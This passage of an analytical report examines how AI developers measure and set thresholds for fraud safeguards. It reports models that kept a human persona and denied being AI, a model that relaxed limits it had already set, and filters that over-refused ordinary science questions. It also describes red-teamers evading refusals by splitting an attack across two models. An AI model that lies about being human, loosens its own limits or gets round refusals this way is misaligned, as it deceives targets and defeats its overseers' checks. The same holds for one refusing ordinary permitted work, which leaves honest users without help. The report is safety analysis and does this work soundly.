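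Studies can also make the opposite error of hiding refusals. In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,648 conversations across ten types of fraud, with models playing both scammer and victim. They put refusals in the same "error" category as repetition and incoherence, and chose models that could keep up the role-play without constant safety interruptions. This suited their aim of studying how scam conversations develop, but a reader looking for evidence about safeguards could mistake a working refusal for a breakdown. Only about 5% of their scams succeeded, far below Squire's rate. They instructed their victims to act like ordinary people facing something possibly suspicious, while Squire's buyers were already willing to pay, which again shows how much the simulated target affects the result.

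A model grader avoids simple word-matching but makes errors of its own. In a study of misaligned models, Gupta and colleagues graded the same answers in different ways. The share marked as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the grading model and how they counted borderline scores. A difference that large could hide a real fall in recall or create a false one. People should therefore re-mark a sample from every genre, since a grader that judges police notices well may judge affection poorly. Squire did a version of this for one genre. A human coder who could not see the automated labels agreed with 92 of 100, and the disagreements led to clearer rules about what counts as a refusal.

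### What developers and researchers have published

Current safety reports give little information about how refusals vary by genre. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra handles requests to commit fraud more safely than its predecessor, but it gives no fraud figure and no results by genre. Anthropic summarises Claude Mythos 5.1's results for harmful requests as a whole, reporting few wrongful refusals but somewhat more frequent undesirable responses to single requests than from recent Claude models. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also reports both harmless responses and wrongful refusals, which is good practice because neither figure means much alone. But a model could have the same two averages while handling fake police notices well and romance fraud badly.

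OpenAI has also reported results from MakeMePay, in which one model plays a con artist and tries to get money from another. Squire explains that the test measures how persuasive a model is, so a low score could come as easily from an unpersuasive model as from an honest one.

*FraudBench* (2026), by Wei and colleagues, is closer to the question of intent because it evaluates AI deception in legal terms. According to Squire, it scores the model's response in single exchanges with a user and does not measure what happens to a victim. Single exchanges cannot show whether a model keeps refusing over a long conversation.

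No published test appears to train a model to refuse some genres of fraud and then measure whether it refuses another. Paudel and Stringhini come closest in design, but they tested searches that lead to scam websites. Encouragingly, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to identify which of its alignment tests it had built after training, and to add that observing no failures does not establish reliability. Tests built after training are less likely to have shaped the model, although its training examples may still have covered the same subject.

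Outside researchers cannot run the full test on a commercial model because they do not know which frauds its refusal training covered. They can still measure the matched-pair gap in each genre, and a large gap for romance scams but none for police-fine scams would show that the safeguard depends on the story. The developer would have to disclose which frauds it left out of training, or run the test itself, for researchers to learn whether training on one genre protects people from another.

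## Setting thresholds and choosing a response

A classifier usually returns a score, and someone has to set the threshold at which the company acts. A lower threshold catches more frauds but also stops more honest people. Because fraud is rare, the honest people stopped soon outnumber the fraudsters.

Suppose 1 conversation in 2,000 is fraudulent. A million conversations then contain 500 frauds and 999,500 honest conversations. A safeguard with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 450 frauds and 9,995 honest conversations, so only about 4% of its flags are correct. The table shows how low the false positive rate must be for most flags to be correct.

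| False positive rate | Frauds flagged | Honest conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 450 | 9,995 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 450 | About 1,000 | 31% |
| 0.045% | 450 | About 450 | 50% |
| 0.005% | 450 | About 50 | 90% |

Better recall would barely raise the share of flags that are correct. Even if the first safeguard in the table caught all 500 frauds, that share would still be under 5%.

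A second check helps much more. Suppose a slower classifier rechecks the 10,445 flagged conversations, catching 90% of the frauds and wrongly flagging 2% of the honest ones. That leaves 405 frauds and about 200 honest conversations flagged, so 67% of the remaining flags are correct, but overall recall falls to 81%. This assumes that the two classifiers' errors are independent. If the first wrongly flags a sincere love letter, the second often will too, unless it has more text to read.

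### Honest people who look suspicious

The honest conversations in that example would come mostly from people whose work or private life resembles fraud, such as translators, people seeking dating advice, salespeople with a real deadline, novelists and fraud trainers. A refusal would waste time for most of them, but someone asking whether they are being defrauded could lose their savings as a result.

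OpenAI's *Scam-Spotting and Stopping*, a newsletter from September 2025, estimates that people send ChatGPT about 15 million messages a month to check for scams. If a safeguard wrongly refused 1% of them, 150,000 messages a month would go unanswered. The newsletter also reports a poll of 1,034 US adults, in which 36% had used AI to help spot a scam, though only 16% of older adults had.

*State of Scams in The United States of America* (2026), a Global Anti-Scam Alliance survey of 3,110 adults, found that 82% had encountered a scam in the past year and 43% had interacted with a scammer. Nine percent lost money or data, and only 4% reported the incident to the authorities. A chatbot may therefore be one of the few places where some victims describe what is happening.

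OpenAI estimates that there are up to three scam checks for every attempted scam. By that rough estimate, if a filter reacted only to fraudulent wording and flagged both uses equally, up to three quarters of its flags would be on people protecting themselves. The true ratio is uncertain because OpenAI can count only the misuse it recognises, and friendly romance messages are easy to miss. In *Event Recap*, OpenAI investigator Jack Stubbs argues that giving everyone a tool for checking scams will prevent far more harm than banning scammers. He gives no measurements of either effect, and his employer sells such a tool, but his argument is a good reason to treat a refused scam check as a serious failure.

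Current models rarely refuse harmless requests outright. Anthropic tests this with harmless questions on sensitive subjects, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Five recent models refused between 0% and 0.59% of these questions through the developer interface, without added instructions. Four of the models refused between 0.34% and 1.54% on claude.ai, where Anthropic adds standing safety instructions.

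Claude Fable 5.1's results show the trade-off: with the added instructions, its share of harmless responses to harmful requests rose from 94.67% to 99.53%, but its refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 0% to 0.34%. Better training can ease it, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor in both respects. But even 0.34% is high when fraud is rare. If that rate applied to all the honest conversations in the invented example, about 12% of refusals would be correct. The real share of correct refusals could be higher, since most conversations never touch a sensitive subject.

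Separate filters can block many more honest users than the model does. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that when outside testers ran Claude Fable 5, the system passed about 8% of one firm's tasks, mostly science questions, to an older model. Another firm recorded refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic then rewrote its biology policy to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* reports that the classifier now triggers on far fewer harmless requests. Fraud filters could also block honest users if a policy named subjects such as betting or online dating without describing their honest uses.

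### A different threshold for each response

A company does not have to choose between helping and banning. It can act on weak evidence if a mistake does little harm, and keep its severest measures for strong evidence. Let p be the probability that a conversation is fraudulent, b the benefit of acting if it is, and c the harm of acting if it is not. Acting is worthwhile when

p × b > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently p > c / (b + c)

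Suppose that asking about the user's purpose has a benefit of 49 if the flag is right and does harm of 1 if it is wrong. For a refusal, the benefit is 40 and the harm is 10, and for a ban, they are 100 and 300. The thresholds are then 2%, 20% and 75%. A flag that is right 4% of the time would justify a question but not a refusal, and one that is right 31% of the time would justify a refusal but not a ban.

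The units are invented, and people will disagree about how much of a novelist's lost work is as bad as one lost pension. The formula is still useful because a developer has to state that comparison to use it. It also shows why one threshold cannot suit every request. Refusing to write a payment demand prevents more harm than refusing to write a compliment, and refusing to help a worried victim does more harm than refusing to help a copywriter.

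| Response | Evidence and stage | What it protects | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the purpose | Weak evidence, during contact or trust-building | Honest users, who can explain and continue | A fraudster lies |
| Help with an honest version | Weak or moderate evidence, at any stage | The user's legitimate aim and the target's knowledge of the facts | The user puts the lie back in |
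| Withhold the false identity or payment demand | Moderate evidence, from the turn to money onwards | The target's money | The group writes that part itself |
| Warn the target | Strong evidence, if the model talks to the target | A target about to pay | The target ignores it, or it harms an honest relationship |
| Refuse | Strong evidence, mainly at extraction | The target, from this model's help | The user goes elsewhere |
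| Review the account | A strong signal in one conversation, or several weaker ones | The user's other targets | It exposes private chats and misses divided work |
| Ban the account | Strong evidence across the account | Future targets | The group returns, or an honest user loses access |
| Share signals | Strong evidence that someone has checked | Targets on other services | One company's mistake spreads |

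Asking a question takes little effort, but the model has to ask early enough. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about a request's end goal earlier than previous models did. Reviewers of the later Mythos 5.1 found that it sometimes helped before it had established the user's intent, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. A fraudster can invent a respectable answer, but the answer stays in the conversation. For example, someone who says in the first week that the profile describes a real cousin has trouble explaining why the same cousin has a different biography in the third week.

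Partial help is often better than a refusal. In tests of covert political campaigns, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 helped with legitimate campaign messages but declined to produce a posting schedule and account histories that would have made the accounts look independent. Similarly, a model helping with a dating profile could improve the user's description of their real life but decline to invent a career. Several of Squire's seller models in effect offered an honest version of the sale when they agreed to payment on delivery.

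Translation is harder to do only in part. A model that quietly softened a payment demand would deceive the user, who might be an honest landlord asking for rent. The model should translate accurately or say which part it will not translate.

In any genre, a model that talks directly to the target can refuse to claim to be human. Gressel and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 a human persona and instructions to maintain it. They then asked each model five ordinary questions about being an AI, 20 times per question. None of the 300 answers admitted that the speaker was an AI. All three models have since been replaced, so the result does not measure how current models behave. But the lie is easy for a model to recognise because it has the information the target is asking for. Refusing to tell this lie would not protect a target who is chatting with a human worker using a translation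 tool.

A warning works only if the target believes it. In Squire's experiment, Muse's buyers considered whether a warning was a prompt injection in 35 conversations, and Kimi's did so in five. Human targets would not make that mistake, though someone in love may dismiss a warning for other reasons. If the model only drafts messages for an operator, the operator can delete the warning before the target sees it. A messaging company or bank is then better placed to give it. In Fox News' *OpenAI fights back as scammers use tech to grab cash and data*, Stubbs advised people to check with a trusted second source. That is sensible advice to include in a warning, because secrecy keeps targets from talking to the people they trust.

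Bans need to cover every route a group uses. One of the Cambodian networks that OpenAI described in February used ordinary ChatGPT accounts and also a developer account that ran an automated receptionist, so closing only the chat accounts would have left the receptionist running. In the Poipet case, OpenAI says it also took steps to make it harder for the group to return, but it doesn't describe them.

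Anthropic's practice of passing flagged requests to an older model would do little against fraud. It makes sense for cyberattacks, where the older model is less capable, but a fraud group mostly needs fluent translation, which older models can already provide.

### Strict rules for money, lighter ones for friendship

One reason to be stricter at extraction is that a larger share of flags is likely to be correct. Suppose that 1 in 50 conversations in which a recent online acquaintance asks for money is fraudulent, compared with 1 in 2,000 conversations overall. Among 10,000 such requests, the safeguard with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 180 frauds and 98 honest people. About 65% of its flags are correct, although its recall and false positive rate haven't changed. The evidence is also usually better at this stage, and the immediate loss is larger. During trust-building, the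 same strictness would mostly stop couples, language learners and shy people.

One objection is that by the time anyone mentions money, the model has already helped persuade the target to trust an invented person, and a manager can finish the fraud without any AI. On this view, a strict rule at the extraction stage mainly gives the company a refusal rate that looks good, and lighter measures at earlier stages amount to permitting the fraud.

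The objection is strong for the first target but weaker for the others, because a worker usually courts many people at once. Suppose an account is writing to 30 targets and asks for fake trading profits to show to one of them. If the safeguard stops all help with the invented person, the worker also loses that help with the other 29, before any of them has paid. A strict response to requests about money can therefore interrupt trust-building if it applies to the persona and the account, not just to one message. It still fails if junior workers hand over every target before money comes up.

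For that reason, the threshold should depend on the evidence and not only on the stage. An operator who asks for a forged passport on the first day has given strong evidence at the contact stage, and the model should refuse at once. Waiting for a gradual turn to money would also miss most false police notices. Lighter measures suit friendly messages with no such evidence. They will let some fraudulent courtships continue, and those targets may be hurt even if they never pay. But refusing all affectionate messages would burden thousands of honest people for each fraud it disrupted, and the fraudster could still write the messages without the model.

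### What a refusal achieves when the group has alternatives

The benefit b in the formula is the harm a refusal prevents, not the harm the fraud causes. If half the groups that are refused carry on just as well without the model, the benefit in the invented example falls from 40 to 20. The threshold for refusing then rises from 20% to 33%, so a flag that is right 31% of the time would no longer justify a refusal.

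Some direct evidence suggests that refusals do not stop a determined group. OpenAI banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without it. They also described locally run AI models, especially Chinese ones. A fraud group might find it harder to switch models than this state operation, which had at least hundreds of staff. However, fraud groups need less from a model than a political campaign does.

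Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are an obvious alternative because no company sees the requests. Managers in the compounds avoided Chinese models for fear of surveillance, but this should worry them less if the model runs on the group's own machines. In Squire's test, the sellers most willing to invent an identity were open-weight models. Four of the most compliant models were also far cheaper per payment than the more cautious Claude Opus 5.5, which cost about 13 cents. For a quick fraud in English, a group refused by one company may switch to a cheaper model. Nobody has shown that these models would do as well over months of romance-baiting in several languages.

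A group can also divide the work between models. Outside testers hired by Anthropic spent about 74 hours trying to get working cyberattacks from Claude Fable 5.1. In ten sessions they split the work into requests that each looked harmless, and in four of those they obtained an attack with the help of a second, less capable model. A fraud is easier to divide, because the group can use a piece such as a translated greeting as it is, without combining it with other pieces.

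If a refusal makes AI translation less reliable, a compound could instead use more workers who speak the target's language, and recruiters might traffic some of them. If AI labour becomes cheap enough, the compound may need fewer captives but reach many more targets. Gressel and colleagues warn that automation will not immediately free the people already held there. These possibilities don't justify helping the group, but they are reasons not to count every refused request as a fraud prevented.

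Refusals still disrupt a fraud group, which has to find and test another tool, retrain staff and perhaps accept worse writing. Groups with little technical skill may manage this badly. A developer could measure some of the effect by using signals from messaging companies to check whether messages to targets slow down or appear in fewer languages after a ban. But when a group leaves, investigators lose a source of evidence. OpenAI learned of the Poipet group's debts, targets and genres from its requests. Letting a fraud continue to watch it would harm the targets, so a company should save the evidence, pass on what it can and then cut off the help.

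### Operators who may be trafficked

OpenAI could not determine the circumstances of each person in the Poipet network. Some users made advertisements for "chatter" jobs there, offering flights, meals, accommodation, visas and work permits, while others translated discussions of visa overstays. A recruiter and a captive could use the same account at different times of the day. Other scam workers whom OpenAI observed in 2025 asked about the criminal penalties for online fraud, which either a frightened worker or a calculating one might do.

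A model that declines to translate a payment demand may harm the worker who typed it. Gressel and colleagues found that managers threaten these workers with violence for missed quotas and charge them inflated prices that keep them in debt. The model should still decline, to protect the target, but it can do so without accusing or lecturing someone who may have no choice.

A worker who asks how to recover a passport or reach an embassy should still get an answer. The model should keep in mind that a supervisor may read the screen, and avoid asking for names or locations it does not need. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* notes that this older model's wrongful refusals occurred mainly in three areas, including human trafficking. Newer models refuse fewer harmless requests overall, but the overall rate doesn't measure whether captives who ask for help get an answer, so developers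 should test that case separately.

A ban would cut off this help along with the fraud. One compromise is to block all writing, translation and images for a suspected scam account but leave emergency information available for a time. The group would gain almost nothing from such an account, though a worker would have to know that the information was still available.

Sharing signals with the police is also risky because they may treat everyone in the building as an offender. Gressel and colleagues recommend that governments treat people forced into crime as victims and give them legal immunity and help rebuilding their lives. A company cannot grant immunity, but it can include any signs of detention and debt in the file it sends and involve an anti-trafficking organisation before a raid.
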